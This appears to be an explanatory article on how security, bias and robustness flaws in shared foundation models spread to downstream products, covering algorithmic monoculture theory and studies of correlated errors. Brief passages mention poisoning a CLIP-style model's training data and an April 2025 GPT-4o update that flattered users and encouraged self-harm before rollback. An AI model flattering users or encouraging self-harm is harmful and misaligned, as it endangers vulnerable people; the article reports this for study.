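# Security, bias and robustness flaws in widely shared AI models, and how repairs are prioritised

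## Shared models and the flaws they pass on

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that one organisation trains on broad data, often text and images from across the internet, and that other people adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is a common but unfinished base for other systems, and someone generally has to adapt it before it is useful. Their examples included GPT-3, a text model from OpenAI, and BERT, a language model that Google's search engine already used as one of its signals.

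Most leading models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Transformers add a mechanism called attention, which picks out the most relevant parts of the input, such as the words that determine what a sentence means. The weights contain what the model has learned and many of its flaws, so anyone who copies the weights also copies those flaws.

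A model is only one part of an AI product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Some systems also filter out harmful inputs or outputs, so a flaw in the model may not reach the user. The shared model and its developer are called "upstream", and the people who build on the model and the things they build are called "downstream".

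### Why firms share models, and how they build on them

The main reason for sharing is cost. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and failed and exploratory work adds much more. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. Spending has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts spending on compute and infrastructure by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, though that figure covers more than training.

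Adapting an existing model can cost far less than training a new one. The safety report cites a reported cost of about $10,000, excluding the original training, for adapting DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, with the outputs of a larger model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of shared components in automated decisions, points out that a developer needs many uses of a model to recover the high cost of training it. A firm that wants one AI feature has little reason to train its own model.

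The simplest arrangement is to use a hosted model, which runs on computers that the developer or another provider controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes access through a finished application from access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a firm's own software send requests to the model. A firm with API access can adapt the model without changing its weights by prompting, which means adding instructions or a few worked examples to each request. Even a prompt as short as "TL;DR", added to an article, can improve a model's summary of it.

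Full fine-tuning trains all of a model's weights further on a firm's own data. A firm can also freeze most of the weights and train a small added part, such as extra layers between the existing ones. Bommasani and colleagues cite cases in which such light methods matched full fine-tuning while changing a thousand times fewer parameters. Firms can fine-tune some models without downloading them. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data, in a market where the provider also supplies the computing and the finished product is an online service.

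How developers adapt a shared model affects which flaws their product inherits. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, while full fine-tuning may weaken a flaw, remove it or add a new one. Bommasani and colleagues expected most adaptation to be light, so they expected the shared model's internal properties to determine much of the harm that people experience downstream.

### Three kinds of flaw

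A security weakness is a flaw that someone can exploit. For example, CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a label reading "iPod" stuck to it. The labelled apple is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. If a firm built face recognition on CLIP, a person might be able to evade it by wearing clothes with words printed on them.

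A model can behave unreliably on unusual inputs even when nobody is attacking it. If most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

A model shows demographic bias when its treatment of people or its accuracy differs systematically between groups, such as those defined by sex, race, age or religion. An example is speech recognition that makes more errors with speakers of African American English. Categories of flaw can overlap. Bommasani and colleagues list demographic bias among the false associations that models pick up from data, along with the association between cows and grassy backgrounds.

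### The argument of 2021

Bommasani and colleagues trace the growing uniformity of AI systems, which they call homogenisation. From the 1990s many applications came to share the same learning algorithms, and from about 2010 the same neural network designs. After 2018 they began to share the trained model itself. By 2021 developers built almost all leading language systems from one of a few models, such as BERT. Each project therefore starts with the strengths and flaws of the model it shares.

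Shared models can also pass on strengths. CLIP and an older image model both scored 76% on ImageNet, a standard test of photographs, but CLIP scored 6 points higher on a related set of images and 35 points higher on sketches of the same kinds of object. A product built on CLIP may inherit some of that tolerance for unfamiliar images. Similarly, a model that resists adversarial examples can keep that resistance when it is adapted. The 2021 report compares a foundation model to an operating system, which is an obvious target because so much depends on it, but can also draw on far more resources for defence than any single application.

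The same position makes the model a single point of failure. An attacker who plants malicious examples in its training data might affect every application built on it. In one experiment the report cites, a targeted attack on a CLIP-style model required changing only two of 3 million training examples.

The report varies in how firmly it states that defects spread. The abstract says that the defects of the foundation model "are inherited by all the adapted models downstream", while the introduction says that AI systems "might inherit" the same biases. The weaker wording fits the rest of the report better. The report accepts that a model capable of generating toxic text may be tolerable inside a product with suitable precautions, describes homogenisation as "not inevitable", and calls for more research on whether similar training data causes uniform failures.

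Later work has kept this dependence on both ends of the chain. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024) gives the problem a name and a schematic formula:

harm = g(downstream data, f(original data, model, training method), adaptation method)

Here f stands for the original training, which produces the shared model, and g stands for the harmful effects once someone has adapted it. The formula lists what the harm depends on but does not quantify it, so it cannot be used to determine how much of a flaw survives adaptation. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that, besides models, companies may share training data, network designs and tokenizers (the components that split text into pieces for a model), and that a flaw in one dataset may spread as widely as a flaw in one model.

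Because shared models reach so widely, Bommasani and colleagues argue that the developer of a foundation model bears "greater responsibilities of care" than the developer of an ordinary one. They compare a foundation model to a part used in many cars or aeroplanes, where a manufacturing fault can do damage across whole industries. The comparison is persuasive on reach but weaker on foresight. The maker of a brake knows what it is for, while the developer of a foundation model cannot list its future uses, and Bommasani and colleagues concede that nobody can fully assess a model's harms without knowing how others will deploy it. The developer's extra care therefore does not relieve those who deploy the model of their own responsibility.

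European law has moved towards dividing responsibility for flaws among the firms involved. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to the makers of defective components and software. The EU AI Act places duties on participants along the supply chain, and treats a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system as that system's provider. The same work argues that owning the finished product does not in itself make a firm responsible for layers it cannot control.

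### One flaw in three products

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a speech-recognition model on recordings that include few speakers of African American English. The developer hosts the model and also publishes its weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, copy and alter. Three firms build on it. One uses the hosted version to run a voice assistant. Another downloads a copy, adds a small trained part for legal vocabulary and sells courtroom transcription. The third fine-tunes all the weights of its copy on recorded job interviews and sells interview transcripts to employers.

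All three products may now make more mistakes with the same speakers, though not necessarily to the same degree. Fine-tuning on the interview recordings could narrow the gap if they include many of those speakers, but training on legal vocabulary probably would not.

| Stage | Who could repair the flaw | Who would notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and selecting recordings | The people who assemble the data, by adding speakers | Only someone who counts the recordings by dialect |
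| Training the shared model | The developer, by training it again or further | The developer's testers, if they measure errors separately for each dialect |
| Adapting the model | Each firm, for its own product | The firm's testers, if their test recordings include these speakers |
| Using the product | The firm, by adding human checks or withdrawing the product | The assistant's user, at once; a job applicant, perhaps never, because the employer holds the transcript |

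The people best placed to notice a flaw in a shared model are not the people who could repair it for everyone. Users understand their own use of a system best, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes, but they may not know of failures that others have already found further up the supply chain, and no single organisation controls the whole chain. The developer can make the most far-reaching repair but depends on reports from downstream to learn of the flaw and to find out whether the repair has worked in actual products.

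In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues found no automatic mechanism by which firms that adapt a model could report flaws to its developer. In the imagined case, the courtroom firm might blame its complaints on microphones, and the interview firm might blame its own fine-tuning. Only someone who collected the complaints from all three firms would have reason to suspect the shared model. Bommasani and colleagues proposed public lists of reported issues, like those that open-source software projects keep, and labels on each product that would let people trace a problem to its source. If the developer doesn't repair the model, each firm has to pay for its own repair, and any other firm that adapts the same weights inherits the flaw.

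### Hosted models and downloaded copies

If the complaints do reach the developer and it trains a corrected model, it can fix the voice assistant by replacing the model on its servers. The next request then goes to the new version. The courtroom and interview firms still have the old weights. Each has to hear about the correction, download it, repeat its own adaptation and test its product again. They don't have to do any of this, and the developer may not know they exist.

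A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit or revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against releasing the weights of the most capable systems, points out that the developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. Anyone who has a copy can also remove its safety mechanisms, combine it with other models and pass it on.

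OpenAI has released both hosted and open-weight models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Outside evaluators identified the problem after release, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, but it had no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already had. The comparison shows what a developer can do with each kind of model, not that gpt-oss-120b had a similar flaw. Going back to an older version is also the easiest sort of repair, and it works only when an update introduced the flaw.

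Even when a provider hosts the model, a customer's fine-tuned version has its own weights. Correcting the base model does not change those weights until someone repeats the fine-tuning. A filter that the provider places in front of all its models can cover such customers sooner.

Downloaded copies are also harder to trace. Developers can put identifying marks in a model's weights or outputs, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that these marks are harder to sustain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. Otherwise, developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as abuse of similar hosted models or checks on altered versions posted publicly. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are more often modified and redistributed many times, frequently across borders, which makes it harder to tell who introduced a fault.

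On the other hand, open weights let more people look for flaws and repair them. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 says that flaws in closed models are harder for outside developers to discover. IBM, which publishes the open-weight Granite models, gives the example of a bank whose customised copy names a rival's similar product 1% of the time. With a diagnostic tool, the bank could look for the connections that seem to cause the error and correct them without waiting for IBM. The case is hypothetical and comes from a vendor, but anyone who holds a model's weights can attempt such a repair. The bank's repair would stay in its own copy unless the bank published it and others adopted it.

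How serious these problems are depends on two questions that the 2021 argument could not settle. The first is whether flaws spread with sharing, so that products built on one model fail on the same inputs, or fail the same people, more often than products built on different models. The second is whether repair keeps up. That depends on how many known flaws developers and downstream firms fix, how quickly they fix them, whether their severity scores rank the right flaws first, and whether the repair effort grows as fast as the number of products that rely on the models.

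## What theory predicts when many users rely on one model

Suppose that 100 products each have a 1% chance of failing in any month. On average, one product fails each month whether they run on 100 separate models or all on the same one, but sharing a model can make the failures cluster. If the products fail independently, at least one fails in 63% of months, and the chance that all 100 fail in the same month is 1 in 10^200. If they share everything that could make them fail, all 100 fail together in one month out of 100, on average, and none fail in the other 99.

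Real products fall somewhere between these extremes. The correlation between two products' failures, r, is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. When n products each fail with probability p, and r is the same for every pair, the variance of the number of failures is

n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The term n p(1 − p) is the variance for independent products. The bracket adds the effect of the pairs. Even a small r matters because each of the 100 products has 99 partners. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1.0 failures when r is 0, 3.3 when r is 0.1 and 9.9 when r is 1.

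The correlation alone does not determine the chance that all 100 products fail at once. Suppose r is 0.1 because the products either all fail or all work in a random tenth of months, and fail independently in the rest. The chance that all 100 fail together is then 0.1 × 1%, or 1 in 1,000. But r could also be 0.1 because the failure rate varies from month to month, with the products failing independently at that month's rate. If the rate follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for such problems, the chance that all 100 fail is about 1 in 250 trillion.

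A firm that sells one of these products faces a 1% risk in every case, so it has no reason of its own to avoid the model that everyone else uses. Clustering instead harms people who rely on several of the products, or who would have switched to another when one failed.

### A better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

Algorithmic monoculture is researchers' term for many decision-makers relying on the same model, or on models built from the same parts. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even in normal times, and even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Firms that share an algorithm may therefore take on the risk of a rare disaster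 without getting better results in normal times.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. The candidates differ in true value, which the firms cannot see. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or buy a ranking produced by a shared algorithm. Both kinds of ranking contain random errors, but the algorithm makes fewer. The evaluators' errors are independent, while two firms that use the algorithm receive the same ranking, and so the same errors. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

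A small example shows how this can go wrong. Candidate A is worth 1, B and C are worth 0, and the true order is A, B, C. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to q raised to the number of pairs in the wrong order. A smaller q means a more accurate ranking. Each firm's own judgement has a q of 0.5 and the algorithm has a q of 0.45, so a firm's own ranking puts A first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 60.5% of the time. The table gives the expected value of the person each firm hires.

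| Who adopts the algorithm | Firm using its own judgement | Firm using the algorithm | Both firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.442 | – | 0.884 |
| One firm | 0.430 | 0.465 | 0.895 |
| Both firms | – | 0.439 | 0.877 |

A firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever its competitor does. If the competitor doesn't adopt, the firm gets 0.465 instead of 0.442, and if the competitor does, it gets 0.439 instead of 0.430. So both adopt, and each gets 0.439, less than the 0.442 it had before the algorithm existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

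Sharing the algorithm worsens the firms' combined result because the firm that hires second does worse. When the firms judge separately, the second firm can still pick A if the first overlooks A, and it does so 31.3% of the time. When they share the algorithm, the second firm must take the algorithm's second choice, which is A only 27.2% of the time. That loss of 4.1 percentage points outweighs the 3.4 points the first firm gains from the algorithm's better ranking.

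Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under the Mallows model, two firms can each gain by adopting a shared algorithm and yet both end up worse off than if neither had. This can happen for any set of candidate values and any accuracy of the firms' own judgement. Their proof starts with an algorithm no more accurate than the firms' own evaluators. A firm whose competitor uses that algorithm would rather keep its own evaluator. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. If both firms adopt at that point, each gets what it would have got as the only firm not to adopt. That is less than it had when neither adopted, because its competitor now picks better candidates. A slightly better algorithm makes adoption strictly worthwhile for each firm but still leaves both worse off than if neither had adopted.

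The proof shows only that at least one better algorithm has this effect. In the example, the effect occurs only if the algorithm puts A first between 59.2% and 61.7% of the time. Below that range, only one firm adopts the algorithm, and above it, both firms gain from sharing it. The loss is small, at 0.8% of the original total. In another of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, it is about 4%. Under Plackett–Luce, a common alternative to the Mallows model, sharing a ranking does no harm.

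### How large the loss can be

Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how bad the outcome could get. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that when each firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the firms together still get at least half of the best achievable value, however many firms and algorithms there are. In the example above, the firms get 98% of it (0.877 out of a possible 0.895).

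The proof compares the candidates firms hire when each follows its own interests with those they would hire under the best arrangement. If competitors who chose earlier took candidates worth at least half of the best total, the firms together have at least half. Otherwise, candidates worth more than half of that total were still available when the firms that would have hired them under the best arrangement came to choose. Those firms could have hired candidates at least as good, on average, by switching their source of advice. They did not switch because they were already doing at least as well.

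A market could lose 40% of its value and still satisfy this guarantee, which also depends on two assumptions. The first is that no hire has a negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan had already shown that if some workers cost more than they produce, a shared algorithm can turn an overall gain into an overall loss. The second is that the advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. An algorithm that is systematically biased against some candidates may violate this assumption. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the guarantee falls from a half to a fifth, and if there is no limit on the bias, there is no guarantee.

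### Who gains and who loses in a larger market

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the analysis to many firms and gives applicants their own preferences. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus a random error, which is the same for every firm under monoculture and different for each firm otherwise. The firms have equal numbers of places, with fewer places in total than applicants, and each applicant ranks the firms at random. Under these assumptions, all the firms end up with the same pass mark. They make offers to everyone who scores above it, and each applicant takes the offer they like best.

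In Peng and Garg's model, the number of jobs is fixed, so monoculture changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. This challenges the common worry that monoculture increases systemic failure, where one person gets the bad outcome from everyone they deal with.

The effect is large in one of their illustrations, where true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, errors are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and there are places for half the applicants. Under monoculture the pass mark is 0.5, and an applicant's chance of a job equals their true value. A strong applicant with a value of 0.8 has an 80% chance, and a weak one with a value of 0.2 has a 20% chance. If 25 firms judge separately, everyone has 25 chances of a lucky score, and the pass mark rises to about 0.96. The strong applicant is then almost certain to get a job. The weak one has no chance, because even the luckiest error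 would raise their score only to 0.7.

Firms therefore hire better people when they judge separately. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, the market comes to hire only the best applicants, however inaccurate each firm is on its own. This holds only if very large errors are rare enough. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites a later result by Peng and Garg that when large errors are more common, separate judging ends up no better than choosing at random as the number of firms grows.

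Applicants as a group do better under monoculture, measured by how highly they rank the firm that hires them. Anyone who passes the shared mark passes it at every firm, so they can take their first choice. In the illustration, the strong applicant has an 80% chance of getting their first choice under monoculture and a 20% chance of getting no job. With 25 separate judges, they have about a 34% chance of getting their first choice but almost certainly get some job. Their preference depends on how much they fear unemployment. Monoculture most clearly hurts firms and the good applicants whom the shared algorithm underrates.

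When applicants are judged separately at each place, those who can afford to apply to many places also have an advantage, while under monoculture extra applications make no difference. Peng and Garg mention that US college applicants who sent at least 15 applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

These benefits depend on the number of places being fixed. When an employer's algorithm rejects one applicant, someone else gets the job, but no other speaker benefits when a speech-recognition model mishears one. A shared model can therefore increase the number of people whom every product fails. Peng and Garg also note that their results do not address the concern that monoculture could spread racial or socioeconomic bias.

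### Groups, combined models and missed opportunities

Hedden and Raghavan (a co-author of the 2021 model) ask whether monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole group. Suppose there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs at 90 firms. If all the firms share one algorithm, a group of ten goes without jobs only if that algorithm ranks all ten at the bottom. Ninety separate algorithms could exclude the same group more easily than it may seem, because they don't all have to rank it last. Even a candidate whom every firm ranks second can miss out if each firm has a different favourite.

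If the rankings are random, the group's risk of exclusion is the same whether firms share one algorithm or use separate ones. If bias is so extreme that every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one algorithm is certain to exclude a group, while using separate ones might not. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the argument from exclusion does not favour either system. But an inherited bias may well resemble their extreme case, and then it would matter a great deal whether all the firms use the same model.

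They also point out that a shared system can combine many models. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a single system that averaged the firms' separate estimates chose the best candidates. Firms judging separately did almost as well, and firms sharing an ordinary algorithm did worst. However, someone would still have to collect the data and build all the models, which would give up much of the saving that leads firms to share one.

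Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, concerns learning over time. If a good option performs badly at first by chance, people who share all their information may abandon it permanently. Separate groups are less likely to all make the same mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a population that shares its information is more likely to misidentify the better of two options. Large online platforms reduce this risk by deliberately showing users some results that look less promising.

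### Training models that fail on different people

A developer might try to reduce shared errors by training several models that make different mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied whether this is possible with a single dataset in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. They measured the chance that all the models get the same person wrong. If five lenders' models each wrongly reject an applicant 10% of the time, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000 when their errors are independent and 1 in 10 when the models are identical.

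How much training more models helps depends on where the errors come from. Suppose that one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and that a lender's past records include none of them. Every model trained on those records may then reject such people, because nothing in the data shows that they qualify. A set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of missing the group. Reducing that chance below 1% takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it below 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, under any training method, the amount of data must grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce the chance of joint failure to γ. They do not show that the worst case is typical.

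Other errors come from random choices made during training, such as the model's starting weights. Here, training again on the same data can help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for learning methods whose prediction for a given person rarely changes when the data change but the random choices stay the same. Let e be the chance that one training run gets a person wrong, which must be below one half, and let ρ be a limit on how often the prediction changes. For most datasets, the chance that k models all get the person wrong is then at most

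(2e + √ρ)^k

If e is 5% and ρ is 1%, the limit for five models is 0.03%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. But such stable methods need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues recommend splitting the data and training each model on a different part, unless the developer needs the stability for another reason.

Neither approach removes a flaw that comes from a shared foundation model. Suppose that, of the speech models a developer might train, one in ten would mishear a certain speaker 90% of the time and the rest would mishear them 1% of the time. Three firms each fine-tune a model, and their fine-tuning adds only independent errors. If they start from three separately trained models, all three products mishear the speaker at once about 0.1% of the time. If they start from the same model, this happens 7.3% of the time, though each product's average error rate is 9.9% in both cases. Cohen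 and colleagues show that sharing a base model can never make joint failure less likely. They add that repeating only the fine-tuning cannot generally repair a blind spot in the base model.

If every model the developer might have trained would mishear the speaker equally often, sharing one model would not increase the risk of joint failure. The harm from sharing depends on how much that error rate would have varied among the possible models.

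### What theory cannot show

All these results take the correlation between errors as given or assume something about its source, and they do not show how correlated errors are in real systems. The models of hiring mostly compare fully shared with fully independent judgement, and Hedden and Raghavan call assuming independence implausible. Human recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so their errors overlap even without a shared algorithm. Separately developed algorithms often learn from overlapping data.

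Moving to a shared model may therefore change less than the theory suggests. If the move raised r from 0.3 to 0.6, the standard deviation for the 100 products described at the start of this section would rise from 5.5 failures to 7.7, rather than from 1.0 to 9.9. Products built on the same model may also fail at different times, because their prompts, filters and fine-tuning differ.

Hedden and Raghavan call for empirical studies, ideally of markets that move towards or away from a shared algorithm. A more direct way to estimate the correlation between models' failures is to give many models the same test cases and count how often they fail on the same ones.

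## Measurements of how often different models fail together

A simple count of the people whom several models all fail can mislead, because inaccurate models often fail the same person by chance. *Picking on the Same Person* introduced a measure that allows for this, the homogenization ratio:

ratio = observed rate of systemic failure ÷ rate expected if the systems failed independently

The expected rate of joint failure is the product of the systems' individual failure rates, assuming they fail independently. For example, if three systems each fail 10% of people, all three should fail the same person 0.1% of the time. If the observed rate is 2%, the ratio of observed to expected is 20. A ratio of 1 is what chance would produce, and a ratio below 1 means that the systems tend to fail different people.

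The highest possible ratio depends on the systems' error rates. Three identical systems that each fail 10% of people have a ratio of 100, and three that each fail 1% have a ratio of 10,000. For two systems that each fail with probability p, the ratio is 1 + r(1 − p)/p, where r is the correlation between their failures. If r is 0.3, the ratio is 3.7 when each system fails 10% of people and 30.7 when each fails 1%. Ratios are therefore easiest to compare between systems with similar error rates.

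### Sharing data and sharing a model

The first experiments with the ratio tested whether models that share training data fail the same people. One used a US Census survey to train three models, which predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from the same people or from different people drawn at random from the survey. Each model had the same number of records in both cases.

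Across three datasets and four types of model, sharing the records usually raised the ratio. The models' individual error rates barely changed, so testing each model separately would have missed the effect. There were exceptions, partly because few people are failed by every model, which makes the counts noisy. The ratio was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. An audit that compares only groups could therefore miss people whom every model gets wrong.

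Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. The researchers trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, using three methods: fine-tuning CLIP, freezing it and training a small classifier on its output, and training a network of the same design from scratch. The models trained from scratch had the highest ratio, although the researchers had expected them to have the lowest. The frozen version came next, and full fine-tuning had the lowest. The researchers suggest that models trained only on the celebrity photographs picked up quirks of that collection, and that CLIP's much broader training helped the other models avoid them.

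Freezing the weights of RoBERTa, a language model, again gave a higher ratio than fine-tuning them. But a method that changed only 0.08% of the weights gave about the same ratio as changing them all, so the proportion of shared weights is a poor predictor of shared failure. The RoBERTa tests also measured shared failure only for groups, not individuals, because the texts for each task came from different people.

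None of these experiments compared products built on one foundation model with products built on several. Even the models trained from scratch shared a design and a set of photographs. The results show that adaptation affects joint failure, but not how much a second foundation model would reduce it.

### The same wrong answers from different companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models from many companies. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also asked 20 models to rate 1,800 résumé-job pairs.

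The analysis of multiple-choice questions measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, each question has three wrong options, so models that chose among them at random would match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

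The researchers rated 450 of the résumé pairings themselves and compared the models' ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Résumé ratings are subjective, so some of this correlation may reflect a difference of opinion between models and people.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how each feature of a pair of models relates to agreement when the other measured features stay the same. The table shows the increase in agreement compared with two models of average accuracy from different companies.

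| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés (change in correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points | 0.02, which could be chance |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 points | No data | No data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points | 0.09 |

On HELM, how often two models' wrong answers matched depended far more on the models' accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. A buyer who chooses the two most accurate models from different companies may therefore get a pair whose wrong answers match unusually often.

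Some pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, both got about 22% of the HELM questions wrong, and their wrong answers matched 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A match that close is hard to explain without a common origin, and a customer who bought both would have had no easy way to discover it.

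Shared errors also make it harder to find flaws. Developers often use one model to grade another, and a grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will accept the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that graders gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

### Applicants whom every firm rejects

To see how this correlation might affect job applicants, Kim and colleagues simulated firms that rank résumés with a language model and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms each chose a quarter of the applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a model picked at random from the set, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because the same quarter of applicants would get every interview.

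Using a variety of models therefore prevents much of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but leaves about 60 times as much as random choice would. Random choice is a harsh standard, though, because the 60 résumés came from three fields, including web development and finance, while the firms in each simulated market were all filling the same job, so even firms that judged every applicant perfectly would agree to reject some of them. The 20% therefore measures how often firms agreed, not how often they were wrong.

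The researchers also simulated a market in which each of 30 firms hires one person. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found jobs got firms they liked better, and applying to more firms helped less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was then about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Both results match Peng and Garg's theory. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models. These were more correlated than a random selection of models, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

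### Programs that fail the same tests

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

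In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated an earlier experiment with AI. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed an entry test. When they ran those 48 on a million random inputs, at least two programs failed together on 429 of them, where independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases.

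Using a different agent only modestly reduced shared failures. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents. The programs had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, and the most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. All the agents received the same specification and a small ready-made function for comparing numbers, but they wrote the geometry themselves, so the mistake probably came from the difficulty of the task or from what the models had learned.

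Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. However, one program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and two sound programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). After they discarded programs that failed basic checks, 66% of pairs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. For tests with extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed number, 72% did. The average program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a vote among five programs raised this to 91%. That gain was 44% of what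 it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell to 24% when all five came from the same model.

Counting failed tests may also miss shared faults. The researchers inspected about 650 faulty programs and found that the same fault often produced different patterns of failure. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they relied on totals such as the size of a grid instead of checking how its values connected.

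In these tests, the strongest models' failures overlapped least with those of other models. The two studies used different measures, which may explain why this seems to contradict the leaderboard results. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two programs failed the same test, whatever their outputs. Better models might fail together less often but still give the same wrong answer when they do.

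### Shared parts, shared data or hard questions

Models can appear to share errors even if they have nothing in common. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so all forecasters' errors on an event include the same outcome. If 40% of events happen and two forecasters pick probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors have a correlation of 0.86 even though their forecasts are unrelated. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of a shared flaw. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated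 how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Differences in difficulty can have a similar effect. Suppose that a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and that two models each get 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones wrong, or 20% overall. If their errors are independent within each type of question, both models are wrong on 7.2% of the test, compared with the 4% that an analyst who ignored difficulty would expect.

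Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from HELM and Hugging Face, adjusting for question difficulty. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the adjustment also accounted for especially tempting wrong answers. The excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

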